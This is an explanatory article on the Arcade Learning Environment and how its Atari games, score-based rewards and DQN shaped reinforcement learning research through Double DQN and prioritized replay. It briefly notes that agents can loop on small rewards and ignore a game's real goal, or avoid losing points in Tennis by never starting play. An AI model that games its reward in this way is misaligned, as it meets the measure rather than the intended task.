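# How the Arcade Learning Environment Shaped Reinforcement Learning Research

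## What the Arcade Learning Environment is and what its designers intended

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is free software that lets a computer program play games for the Atari 2600, a home video-game console from 1977. The program receives the picture on the screen, chooses a joystick movement and gets back the change in its score. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning by trial and error, use the games to test their methods. If a method learns to play dozens of unrelated games without instructions for any of them, that is some evidence that it is general.

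The software began in a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, Naddaf's *Game-Independent AI Agents for Playing Atari 2600 Console Games* (2010). In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013) offered it to the field as a standard test. Within months DeepMind, a London AI company, had built the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned several of the games from the screen image alone. The ALE became the field's main benchmark, and *JAXtari* (2026), which presents a rewrite of the games for faster hardware, still describes it as the most used in reinforcement learning. The choices that a few people in Alberta made around 2010, about which games to include and what would count as doing well, therefore influenced much of the field's later research.

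### Learning from reward: the example of Seaquest

In Seaquest, which Activision published in 1982, the player steers a yellow submarine. Sharks and enemy submarines arrive in waves, and destroying one earns 20 points. Picking up a diver earns nothing immediately, but surfacing with six earns 1,000. A shrinking white bar shows the oxygen supply. Surfacing refills the oxygen but removes one diver, and surfacing with no diver aboard destroys the submarine.

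The program that plays the game is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, here the screen image, and chooses an action. Seaquest has ten actions: moving in one of four directions, moving in one of those directions while firing, firing without moving, and doing nothing. The game then advances and the agent receives a reward, a number that in the ALE usually equals the points gained since the previous step. One play-through of the game is called an episode.

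A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action based on what it observes. A good policy for Seaquest would include going up when the oxygen bar gets short. The agent has to learn something like this from the rewards, since nobody programs it in.

What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come. Most methods discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

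$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Naddaf set it at 0.999, so the 1,000 points for six divers, if they are a thousand steps away, count for about 368 now, still far more than the points for one shark. Researchers nevertheless judge agents by their undiscounted score. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that, in practice, agents tend to score better when they train on the discounted sum, which discourages them from putting off points.

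Reward comes after the actions that earned it, sometimes long after, and the agent has to work out which of them deserve the credit. Naddaf's learning agents used a standard algorithm, Sarsa(λ), which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. After every step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

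Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* and *a′* are the next situation and action, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the agent values firing at 10, the torpedo destroys a shark for 20 points, and the next estimate is also 10. The reward and the next estimate together give a value of 20 + 0.999 × 10, or about 30. With α at 0.1, the agent raises its estimate a tenth of the way, from 10 to 12. The λ in the name refers to a refinement that also spreads each correction over the actions of the last few moments. Over thousands of episodes, the turns and dives that line up a shot also gain value from the points for hitting a shark.

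This only works if the agent sometimes reaches the reward by chance. Naddaf's agents used the simplest form of exploration: they took the action with the highest estimate nine times in ten and a random action otherwise. That is enough to hit a shark, but it is a poor way to discover that a submarine on the seabed with an empty tank needs a long, unbroken run of "up" actions.

Seaquest has far too many possible screens to store a separate estimate for each, so the agent has to generalise from features of the image. One of Naddaf's agents divided the screen into a grid of 16 cells by 14, checked which of eight colours appeared in each cell, and added up a learned weight for each feature it found. This kind of sum has trouble with Seaquest because surfacing is usually a waste until the submarine holds a full load of divers, when it becomes the best move even though only a small patch of the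 screen has changed. Naddaf suggested richer features or neural networks as the remedy.

### How a cartridge becomes a test

The ALE is built on Stella, an open-source emulator, a program that reproduces the console's hardware on an ordinary computer. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the console had only 128 bytes of working memory, and a typical cartridge held 2 to 4 kilobytes of code. The ALE provides agents with images 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and the console draws 60 of them a second.

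The joystick has three positions on each of two axes, giving nine in all, and a fire button that is either up or down, so there are 18 possible actions (Farebrother and Castro, 2024, *CALE*). Many games don't use all of them. Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a wall of bricks, needs only four. By default, the current version of the ALE offers an agent only the actions that have an effect in the game.

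The score was hard to extract because the console has no separate output for it. It is stored in the console's 128 bytes of memory, and Naddaf had to find the location by hand for each game. The ALE reads those bytes and reports the change in score from one frame to the next. For Boxing, Naddaf made the reward the player's score minus the opponent's. The thesis version usually detected the end of a game by watching the count of remaining lives, which could lag up to 200 frames behind the death.

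The resulting exchange has barely changed. *AtariBench* (2026), a test for AI models that handle both images and text, still sends the ALE an action number and receives an image, a reward, end-of-game signals and some side information. Any program that can handle this exchange can play every supported game, which is much of the reason the software spread so easily.

Speed helped too. Naddaf's version could emulate 2,000 frames a second, enough to get through a full day of play in about 43 minutes.

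The emulator can also save the complete state of a game and restore it later. In Seaquest, for example, a program can save the state, hold the stick left for 15 frames, record what happens, restore the state, and try right instead. Repeating this builds a tree of possible futures, from which the program picks the branch with the most points. A search agent of this kind looks ahead using a perfect simulator of the game, as a chess program does, and doesn't learn anything. It cannot look very far ahead because the number of possible futures grows too quickly. Naddaf calculated that with only four actions and a new choice on every frame, a complete search one minute ahead would need a number of frames with more than two thousand digits. On Seaquest, the better of the thesis's two search methods looked up to 600 frames ahead, or ten seconds.

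### Why old commercial games

On their project page at the University of Alberta, the researchers blamed slow progress towards broadly capable agents partly on the lack of a widely accepted measure of general ability. AI programs had mastered chess and backgammon, but with methods built for each game. Reinforcement learning researchers usually first tested a new method on one or two small problems they had written themselves.

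The standard example was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Two numbers, the car's position and speed, describe the whole situation. Naddaf complained that readers could learn very little about robot football or flying a helicopter from a slight improvement on Mountain Car. Researchers also tuned their methods separately for each problem and seldom reported how much work the tuning had taken.

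Marc Bellemare, Yavar Naddaf, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling set three conditions for a better set of test tasks. The tasks should be varied enough to support a claim of generality, each should be interesting enough to represent problems an agent might meet in practice, and someone other than the experimenter should have made them. The last condition guards against what they call experimenter's bias, in which a researcher who designs both the test and the method can unknowingly shape one to suit the other. Atari games meet this condition because the programmers who wrote them around 1980 wanted to entertain people and had no learning algorithm to favour.

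Pong shows the benefit of the third condition. Researchers had already written versions of this bat-and-ball game, with simple physics and episodes of 200 to 1,000 steps. Episodes of the Atari version can last 10,000 steps, and its bat responds so oddly to the joystick that predicting its position requires knowing the last 18 actions. A researcher designing a clean experiment would not have included that behavior. Bellemare and colleagues regarded such quirks as a strength because the real world is full of them.

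Only the games were independent of researchers. Researchers chose the console, partly because it was easy. Naddaf's list of its attractions includes simple graphics, a small set of actions and fast emulation. Amii's *Arcade Learning Environment*, a short description by the Alberta institute where the project is based, similarly describes the games as hard enough to challenge an agent and simple enough to allow progress. Researchers also chose which games to include and which number to treat as the reward. Thirteen years later, *JAXtari* still makes almost the same argument, presenting independence as Atari's special advantage over environments that researchers build.

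The designers intended the ALE for more than the use that made it famous. They also proposed it for planning, learning a model of how a game works, imitating other players, carrying skills from one game to the next, and developing agents that act out of something like curiosity. They did not expect the field to stay on the Atari for long. Bellemare and colleagues wrote that once programs could play Atari games in general, researchers could move on to the Commodore 64, then to Nintendo's consoles, and so on towards current ones.

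### Five games for tuning, fifty for the test

Every learning method has settings that somebody must choose, such as α and γ above, and settings chosen on a game will suit that game. A large library of games, unlike Mountain Car alone, let researchers choose a method's settings on some games and test the method on others. Bellemare and colleagues did all their design and tuning on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and then tested the finished agents on 50 held-out games, which had played no part in development.

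Naddaf had used the same scheme with four tuning games. According to the thesis, the 50 games came from Wikipedia's list of Atari games, which had 595 entries in August 2009. Naddaf kept the 123 that had their own page, offered a single-player mode, ran in the emulator and were neither prototypes nor adult-themed, then drew 50 of those at random.

An experiment with Freeway shows why the separation matters. The player walks a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and scores one point on reaching the far side. All three of Naddaf's general learning agents averaged zero, while holding the joystick up scored 5. Naddaf then built an agent for Freeway alone, which received the positions of the chicken and the cars directly and a penalty for every step it took to cross. After 0.1% of the usual training, it played better than Naddaf did. A researcher who can study an Atari game first can easily build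 an agent that plays it well, so a score on a game the researcher has tuned for is weak evidence of general ability.

In the 2013 tests, the learning agents all used Sarsa(λ) and differed in how they represented the screen or the memory. Bellemare and colleagues compared them with three trivial players. One pressed buttons at random, one repeated the single action that scored best in that game, and one did the same with an occasional random move. The learning agents beat these baselines on 40 of the 55 games. In a few of the others, such as Tennis, the best policy was never to start playing, because that avoided losing points.

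The held-out games immediately revealed a weakness in one method, DISCO, which tried to pick out moving objects and sort them into types. It did reasonably well on the five tuning games but far worse on the fifty held-out games. It would have looked sound if it had been tested only on the tuning games. Later researchers were less strict about separating tuning from testing. By 2017, Machado and colleagues had found that some chose their settings on the entire suite, and some chose them separately for each game.

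Search did much better than learning, with the best score on 49 of the 55 games. The comparison favors search, because a search agent can try moves in a copy of the game before making them, while a learning agent has only actual play to learn from. Search was also very slow, at about two frames a second in the thesis. But the result showed that most games allowed much higher scores than the learning methods of 2013 achieved.

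Neither approach worked on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores an underground maze of ladders, ropes and skulls and must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. All five of Naddaf's agents, including those that used search, had average scores that rounded to zero. Bellemare and colleagues named the game as one that seemed to need high-level planning far beyond their methods.

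### Putting different games on one scale

Points mean different things in different games. Twelve is a good score in Freeway and a hopeless one in Seaquest, so an average of raw scores would mostly reflect the games with the biggest numbers. Bellemare and colleagues tried several ways of rescaling, against a random player, against a set of simple baselines, and against the other algorithms in the comparison. The version that became standard uses a person, and it arrived with the DQN. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, give the formula for what researchers now know as the human-normalised score:

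$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Random play gets 0 and the reference human gets 1, or 100%. In DeepMind's work the human was a professional games tester.

Naddaf's Seaquest results illustrate human-normalised scoring, with Naddaf as the human player. Random play averaged 27 points, Naddaf 1,286 and the best learning agent 129. The agent's human-normalised score is (129 − 27) / (1,286 − 27) = 102 / 1,259, or about 8%. The better search agent averaged 573, which gives 43%. An agent that does worse than random play gets a negative score, and one that does better than the human scores above 100%. The scores depend on the human's skill, because a more practised player would have lowered both percentages. Later re-analyses found further faults in averaging such scores across games.

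### Dense reward, one player, and what that left out

Seaquest gives a reward every time a torpedo hits. Reward that arrives this often, every few actions, is called dense. Montezuma's Revenge has sparse reward, which comes only after a long sequence of correct actions. The difference matters because the learning rule above has nothing to learn from until it receives a first reward. Naddaf illustrates the extreme case with an imaginary machine that has two levers. It pays a fortune for one sequence that even a person would not find without a hint, which is 25 pulls on the left lever, 25 on the right and 50 more on the left. It pays nothing for any other sequence.

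Rewards are fairly dense in most Atari games. Naddaf judged that random play was very unlikely to score in about one in five of the 50 test games. The rest are largely games of shooting, dodging and collecting that award points often and in small amounts, probably because this kept people playing at home. The agents did better on the games with frequent rewards. For example, the agent with the coarse colour grid beat the best single repeated action on 62% of those games, but on only 30% of the others.

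"Dense" is relative, however. Farebrother and Castro compared the rewards that exploring agents collected in the ALE with those from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot-like bodies that learn to run or balance. Steps with no reward were more common in Atari than in most of the control tasks. Even so, the ALE has few games where blind trial and error finds no reward, so a method could do badly on all of them and still get a good result on the ALE as a whole.

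The ALE's designers deliberately limited it to one player. Naddaf noted that many cartridges have a two-player mode and that a second joystick would make the console attractive for studying several learners at once, but set the idea aside, and test games had to have a single-player mode. The opponents in Boxing or Tennis are fixed routines in the cartridge that do not learn, so an agent that finds a weakness can exploit it indefinitely, and it never has to cooperate, bargain or predict what another learner will do next. Support for several players came only in 2020 and is largely separate. Farama Foundation's *Atari Environments*, a page by the non-profit that now maintains the ALE, refers readers to another package for the twenty or so multi-agent games.

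Language was missing as well. A child who bought Seaquest in 1982 could read in the manual what the divers were for, and Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the current documentation, still refers readers to the games' manuals for how each game awards points. The agent gets no manual, and nobody can tell it what to do or ask what it is doing. The current list of games includes Hangman and Word Zapper, but the agent receives their words only as coloured pixels and its feedback as points.

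The ALE has no way to express a goal other than score. Score fits Seaquest fairly well, because the game's designers attached points to most of what they wanted players to do. It fits less well in games where a person would say the aim is to finish a journey or see what is in the next room. Machado and colleagues, who included three of the ALE's four original authors, acknowledged that a higher score is not necessarily a sign of progress in AI, since in some games an agent can collect small rewards in an endless loop and ignore what a human would call the main goal. They still kept score as the measure because everybody used it.

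## The deep Q-network and the spread of the benchmark

DeepMind's program learned almost entirely from the screen image and the score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) described the first DQN, which learned seven of the ALE's games. In February 2015, a larger team published an improved version, tested on 49 games, in the *Nature* paper *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2015). Its nineteen authors included Marc Bellemare and Joel Veness, two of the ALE's four designers.

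Few researchers had expected a neural network to work here. Two decades earlier, TD-Gammon, a program that used a small neural network, had learned backgammon by playing against itself and had reached the level of the best human players. Attempts to repeat this in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many people concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. Theorists also showed that a neural network's estimates could diverge under this kind of training, never settling on stable values. Most researchers went back to weighted sums of features, like Naddaf's, which have better guarantees. Aske Plaat, who wrote *Learning to Play*, recalls that many Master's theses by "stubborn students" had confirmed that neural networks were too slow and inaccurate for games.

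### Q-learning

DQN builds on Q-learning, an older algorithm that differs from Sarsa in one term:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Sarsa corrects its estimate using the value of the action the agent takes next, which may be a random one. Q-learning uses the highest estimate available in the next situation, whatever the agent goes on to do. Suppose a torpedo in Seaquest has just earned 20 points, and the agent now values surfacing at 14 and moving left at 6. If the agent moves left at random, Sarsa uses 6, while Q-learning still uses 14. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99, Q-learning moves its old estimate towards 20 + 0.99 × 14, or about 34.

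The agent can therefore learn about its best play while behaving partly at random. It can also learn from records of games it played earlier, when it was worse, and DQN depends heavily on these records.

DQN's discount factor of 0.99 makes it fairly short-sighted. It chooses an action on every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, and a reward 69 decisions ahead, less than five seconds away, counts half as much as an immediate one.

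### The network and its input

To estimate Q from a picture, DQN uses a convolutional network, the kind of neural network that had recently transformed image recognition. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter responds to one pattern wherever it appears, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognize a shark separately at every position on the screen. The 2015 version has three such layers, with 32, 64 and 64 filters. A layer of 512 units combines their outputs, and a final layer produces an estimated Q for each available action. For a game that uses all 18 actions, the network has about 1.7 million adjustable weights.

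Earlier Atari agents had more help than DQN in detecting objects. Mnih and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that the best of them removed the static background and treated each of the console's 128 colours as a separate channel. Many Atari games draw each type of object in its own colour, so this came close to giving the agent the objects' locations. DQN receives greyscale images and has to learn to detect objects itself.

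The program first shrinks each image to 84 by 84 pixels. The 2013 version also cropped the image, only because the team had borrowed image-recognition code for graphics processors that needed square images. The console could draw only a few moving objects at a time, so in some games certain objects appear only on alternate frames and flicker. The 2015 version takes the higher value of each pixel over two consecutive frames, which keeps every object visible.

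The deep Q-network receives the four most recent processed frames, stacked into one input, because a single frame cannot show which way the ball in Breakout is travelling. The agent has no memory beyond these frames, so it cannot take into account an event from half a minute ago that left no trace on the screen.

An agent that chooses an action only on every fourth frame, and repeats it in between, can play about four times as many games in the same computing time. In the 2013 experiments, this made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible to the agent, because they blinked in step with the skipped frames. The team used every third frame for that game, the only setting they changed between games.

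### Keeping the estimates from running away

Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the average squared gap between its estimate and the Q-learning target:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^{-}) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

The symbol θ⁻ stands for an older copy of the weights. Adding this copy and the replay memory, which supplies the samples for the average, stops the procedure from diverging.

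Without a replay memory, the network would train on frames in the order they arrive. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, and later frames depend on which action the agent currently rates highest. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose highest-rated action is to move left, so its training data soon come mostly from the left-hand side of the screen. If moving right becomes the highest-rated action, the data shift to the right-hand side, and the network can get stuck or swing back and forth.

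Experience replay, a technique that Long-Ji Lin had described in 1993, breaks this loop. At each step, the agent stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. It keeps the most recent million of these records and trains on 32 at a time, drawn at random. Each record can be used in many updates, and each batch mixes play from many stages of learning. The authors compared this to how the brain's hippocampus seems to replay recent experience during rest. They also admitted as a weakness that random drawing gives a rare, informative step no more weight than a routine one.

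The older copy of the weights deals with a different feedback loop. The target in the formula includes an estimate of the next screen's value, and the next screen usually looks much like the present one. Raising the estimate for one screen therefore tends to raise it for the next, which raises the target, and the estimates can keep rising. In the 2015 version, a frozen copy of the network, called the target network, calculates the targets, and the program replaces it with the current network only at intervals. The 2013 algorithm had no separate target network.

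Scores fell when the team disabled the replay memory or the target network, or replaced the convolutional network. Kumaran and Hassabis described the drop from disabling replay as severe.

DQN introduced no new exploration method, however. It started by acting entirely at random, reduced the share of random actions to one in ten over the first million frames, and then stayed at that rate, which Naddaf had also used.

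### What reward clipping changes

The score changes by one point at a time in Pong, but by 20 or 1,000 points in Seaquest. Larger rewards produce larger errors and therefore larger corrections, so a step size that suits Pong could ruin learning in Seaquest. Mnih and colleagues avoided this problem by clipping rewards during training. They changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, and left zeros alone. They still tested the trained agents on the real score.

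Clipping has no effect in Pong, where every point is already worth 1, but it matters a great deal in Seaquest. Surfacing with six divers earns 1,000 points, as much as shooting fifty sharks. If the game awards those points in one step, clipping reduces them to the value of a single shark. An agent trained this way has little reason to spend time collecting divers when it could be shooting, so in effect it learns to score often, regardless of how many points each score is worth.

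Clipping rewards allowed DQN to use the same settings in every game, but both papers acknowledged that it could hurt performance because the agent could not tell large rewards from small ones. In games with rewards of different sizes, DQN was trained on a somewhat different objective from the game score used to evaluate it.

### Seven games, then forty-nine

The 2013 scores were uneven. The last column gives human-normalised scores, calculated from the averages that Mnih and colleagues reported.

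| Game | Random play | Best earlier learning agent | DQN | Human | DQN, human-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

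DQN beat the human on three games and the earlier learning agents in the table on all seven. "Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" claimed a record on only six, because a method that evolved a separate network for each game had achieved a higher score in a single game of Space Invaders. The paper described Beam Rider as close to human performance, which overstates a result of 53%. It attributed the poor results on Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders to the need for long-term strategies. Reward clipping may also have contributed to the Seaquest result, but the scores alone are not enough to separate the two explanations.

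For the Nature paper, the team trained DQN for much longer, the equivalent of about 38 days of continuous play on each game. The games tester who set the human scores practiced each game for about two hours. DQN outperformed the best earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. On 29 games, or 59%, it scored more than 75% of the tester's score, the team's chosen threshold for performance broadly comparable with a human's. The phrase "human-level control" in the paper's title therefore means passing a threshold somewhat below the tester's score on a majority of the games.

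DQN's best games relative to the human tester included Video Pinball, Boxing and Breakout. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball up behind it, where the ball destroys many bricks by itself. Mnih and colleagues cited this as an example of a fairly long-term strategy. Montezuma's Revenge came last, just below Private Eye and Gravitar, and they cited it as an example of the games that required long-range planning and still defeated every existing agent. Seaquest was ninth from the bottom even after the longer training.

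### One recipe for every game

DQN drew attention for using one network design, one learning algorithm and one set of settings on every game, a claim that appears in both papers' abstracts. Beating a person at Breakout was not very remarkable in itself, since a programmer could write code that makes the bat follow the ball. Kumaran and Hassabis, announcing the Nature paper on Google's research blog, called it striking that the program worked "out of the box" across such different games.

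The team trained a new network from scratch for each of the 49 games, so a network trained on Breakout had learned nothing about Pong. The network architecture, learning algorithm and hyperparameters stayed the same across games.

The claim holds up fairly well on those terms. The team chose the settings in an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider) and kept them unchanged for the other 44. Bellemare and colleagues had recommended a similar procedure, and three of the five tuning games were the same as theirs. The agent did get some help beyond the screen and the score. In games with a life counter, training treated each lost life as the end of an episode, so that dying cut off all future reward. The team listed the life count among the prior knowledge it had used.

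The ALE made it possible to state and check this claim. The team chose the 49 games because other researchers had already published scores on all of them.

### From a result to a default

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a few weeks after the first paper. The 2013 paper lists the authors' affiliation as DeepMind Technologies, and the Nature paper lists it as Google DeepMind. The timing is weak evidence for the popular idea that the Atari results attracted Google, which might equally have wanted the company's staff or its wider research plans. Neither paper discusses the sale.

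Google made use of the results afterwards. In their announcement, Kumaran and Hassabis moved from Atari to consumer products, imagining a user who tells the Google app to "plan me a great backpacking trip through Europe". In 2018 Machado and colleagues called DQN "much publicized" and wrote that the number of papers using the ALE had "exploded in recent years". They presented DQN as a success that came out of researchers' interest in the ALE. DQN very probably increased that interest too, since anyone who wanted to improve on the field's most famous agent needed the games it had played.

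In 2016 OpenAI, then a new AI laboratory, made the games much easier to get. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) presented a free collection of test tasks that all exchange actions, observations and rewards with the agent in one standard way, much as the ALE does. The first test release included Atari games, running on the ALE, along with small textbook problems, the board game Go and simulated robots. A researcher who had written an agent for one task could try it on an Atari game with hardly any new code. *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022), which presents a later toolkit, credits Gym with advancing the field by removing this integration work. It names the ALE and the robot simulator MuJoCo as the additions that gave Gym its large set of tasks.

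Gym did not enforce the separation between tuning games and test games. Brockman and colleagues noted that without a hidden test set, somebody has to check whether a method has "overfit" to its tasks, and that running everybody's code on unseen tasks would be expensive. Instead, they asked users who posted scores on Gym's website to publish their code and describe their settings, and hoped that other users would review them. They also warned that final scores could come to reflect how much computing power researchers had, and urged researchers to report how quickly an agent learned.

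Gym also inherited the ALE's restriction to one player. Its makers listed multi-agent tasks as future work in 2016, but according to *Unified Distributed Environment*, Gym still did not support them six years later.

Shared code for the agents followed. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes Gym as the "de facto standard" interface for deep reinforcement learning. It lists five popular libraries that work with Gym's maintained successor, also called Gymnasium: Stable Baselines3, CleanRL, Tianshou, RLlib and Dopamine. Google's Dopamine, which Bellemare helped to write, focuses on DQN and its variants. A newcomer could now download the games, a working DQN and a set of published scores to beat. Anyone who preferred a new test would have had to build it, run the standard agents on it and persuade reviewers that it mattered.

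### What the counts show

Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, proposed a version of the benchmark that needs less computation because it uses only a few of the games. To show how dominant the ALE was, they compared its citations in March 2022 with those of four other benchmarks in which an agent sees images and chooses from a fixed set of actions. The ALE had 2,295 citations. ViZDoom, based on the shooting game Doom, had 610, DeepMind Lab 380, Procgen 166 and Gym Retro 119. They write that the ALE had more than double the citations of the other four combined, but their own figures for the four add up to 1,275, so the ratio is 1.8.

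The ALE paper leads partly because it appeared in 2013, three years before the ViZDoom paper, and so had longer to collect citations. It also gathered more per year, about 260 against roughly 105 for ViZDoom. The comparison leaves out benchmarks for continuous control, such as the simulated robots that run on MuJoCo, so it does not measure the ALE's share of reinforcement learning as a whole.

Citation counts are also an imprecise measure of how many papers used the ALE. Some papers cite it only to say that they tested on something else, while others may run Atari games through Gym and cite only Gym. A narrower measure is the number of algorithms with published scores. Aitchison and colleagues gathered results for 116 algorithms, mostly from Papers With Code, a website that collected results, but only 62 had scores on at least 40 of the 57 games that had become the standard set.

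Only one of the 17 algorithms that the website listed with scores on all 57 games came from outside Google and DeepMind. Aitchison and colleagues blame the cost of training. They report that in the five years after the Nature paper, the amount of play used to train the leading agents grew more than a thousandfold, much faster than the price of computing fell. Anybody could use the free software to test an agent on a handful of games, but reaching the top of the full table required a great deal of computing power.

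Other parts of machine learning concentrated on a few tests as well. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets researchers used between 2015 and 2020. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 kinds of task, such as sentiment analysis. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes:

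$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times researchers used dataset *i*, *n* is the number of datasets and $\bar{x}$ is the average use. The result is 0 when papers use all the datasets equally and approaches 1 when nearly all of them use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a Gini of 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task's research community, Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 in five years. They found a weaker trend in language research.

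The formula gives 0.67 for the five citation counts above, with the correction that Koch and colleagues use for small samples. The comparison is rough because it counts citations rather than uses and covers only five benchmarks, which Aitchison and colleagues picked. Still, it puts the ALE's dominance slightly above the middle of the range for machine learning, where one or two benchmarks often get most of the attention.

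That makes it harder to explain the ALE's success by anything special about Atari. Koch and colleagues describe pressures that apply to any established benchmark. A shared test lets researchers agree quickly on whether a method is an improvement, and a good score on a familiar test makes a paper look more legitimate. Building a new test is slow and earns less credit than developing a new algorithm. Koch and colleagues also found that the most heavily used datasets came from a handful of elite institutions. The ALE fits this pattern only in part, because a university group in Alberta built it and a well-funded company made it famous.

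Counts like these are evidence that attention was concentrated, but they don't explain why the methods improved. Deep learning was already transforming image and speech recognition when DeepMind turned to Atari, and Mnih and colleagues gave that success as their reason for trying deep learning. Plaat credits GPU power with making the 2013 result possible. DeepMind also had the money to train 49 networks for the equivalent of 38 days of play each. Without the ALE, a similar team with the same GPUs might have made much the same breakthrough on other games.

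The benchmark's influence is easier to trace in the details of the research. The set of 49 games came from earlier ALE papers, and researchers clipped rewards because the games in the suite had very different scoring systems. According to Aitchison and colleagues, DeepMind reported results for its next well-known Atari agent, A3C, on five of DQN's original seven games. Cheap computing can explain why a neural network learned to play Atari in 2013, but it does not explain why researchers kept using the same games, such as Beam Rider.

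## What a decade of algorithms was built to improve

After 2015, researchers trying to improve on DQN could compare their results with its published scores on 49 games. They could change one part of the program, retrain it, and see which scores rose. Many of the field's best-known papers over the next few years did this, and DeepMind researchers wrote most of them. The parts they changed show what they thought limited the agent's performance.

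DQN trained on each game for 200 million frames, choosing an action on every fourth frame, for a total of 50 million decisions. Later algorithms mostly kept this amount of training, and it became the standard. At 60 frames a second, it is just over 38 days of play.

### Estimates that run too high

Q-learning builds its target from the highest estimate in the next situation. Suppose that at some moment in Breakout each of the four actions is worth 10, and the network estimates them at 10.8, 9.6, 10.1 and 9.5. The estimates are right on average, but Q-learning uses the highest, 10.8. Next time a different action may be overestimated, and Q-learning will use that estimate instead.

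If *m* actions are equally good and the errors fall evenly between −1 and 1, the average excess is

$$\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

The overestimate is 0.6 for Breakout's four actions and 0.89 for the full set of 18. It also accumulates, because the estimate for one screen is used in the target for the screen before it. In an extreme case where every step adds another 0.6, the total error with a discount factor of 0.99 grows to 0.99 × 0.6 / 0.01, or about 59.

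Researchers had known since 1993 that Q-learning can overestimate the value of actions, and Hado van Hasselt had proposed a remedy, Double Q-learning, in 2010. Nobody knew whether the problem was common in practice or did any harm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) tested this by comparing DQN's estimates with the discounted rewards the trained agent actually collected. They found overestimation in all 49 games. It did little harm in Pong, where DQN still played optimally, because raising every estimate equally doesn't change which action has the highest one. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, however, the agent's scores fell as its estimates rose sharply.

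Their agent, Double DQN, changes one term. The current network, with weights θ, chooses the next action, and the older copy that DQN already keeps, with weights θ⁻, supplies its value:

$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^{-}\big)$$

In the Breakout example, the current network still picks the first action, but the older copy may value it at 9.9. An action gets an inflated value only if both networks overestimate it.

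Double DQN raised the median human-normalised score over the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7% with all of DQN's settings unchanged. The gains were uneven. Road Runner went from 233% to 617%, while Centipede fell from 63% to 21% and Montezuma's Revenge stayed at zero. In Double Dunk, a gain of twelve points raised the normalised score from 17% to 397%, because the human tester had beaten random play by only about three points.

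Double DQN's older copy of the network is only a partial check on overestimation, because it shares many of the current network's errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that overestimation persists in Double DQN. The paper's agent trained two sets of estimates, each supplying values for the other, as in the 2010 Double Q-learning algorithm. It overestimated less than Double DQN and beat it on 47 of 57 Atari games. Ten years after Double DQN, researchers were still working on overestimation and using Atari games to measure it.

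### Which experiences to replay

DQN trains on random samples from its last million steps, so it spends most of its time on routine ones. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) illustrated the problem with a small artificial task in which the agent must choose the right one of two actions *n* times in a row. Any mistake ends the episode. Random play succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or once in 65,536 attempts when *n* is 16, and the one useful memory is then stored among thousands of near-identical failures.

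Their method ranks memories by surprise. The agent already calculates the gap δ between its estimate and the target, and it now draws memory *i* with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = |\delta_i| + \epsilon$$

The small constant ε gives every memory some chance of being replayed. With α at 0.6, the value Schaul and colleagues chose, the agent replays a memory with an error of 0.8 about three and a half times as often as one with an error of 0.1. Replaying high-error memories more often would distort the averages that the network learns, so the program also makes smaller corrections from them. It phases in this adjustment during training, reaching full strength at the end.

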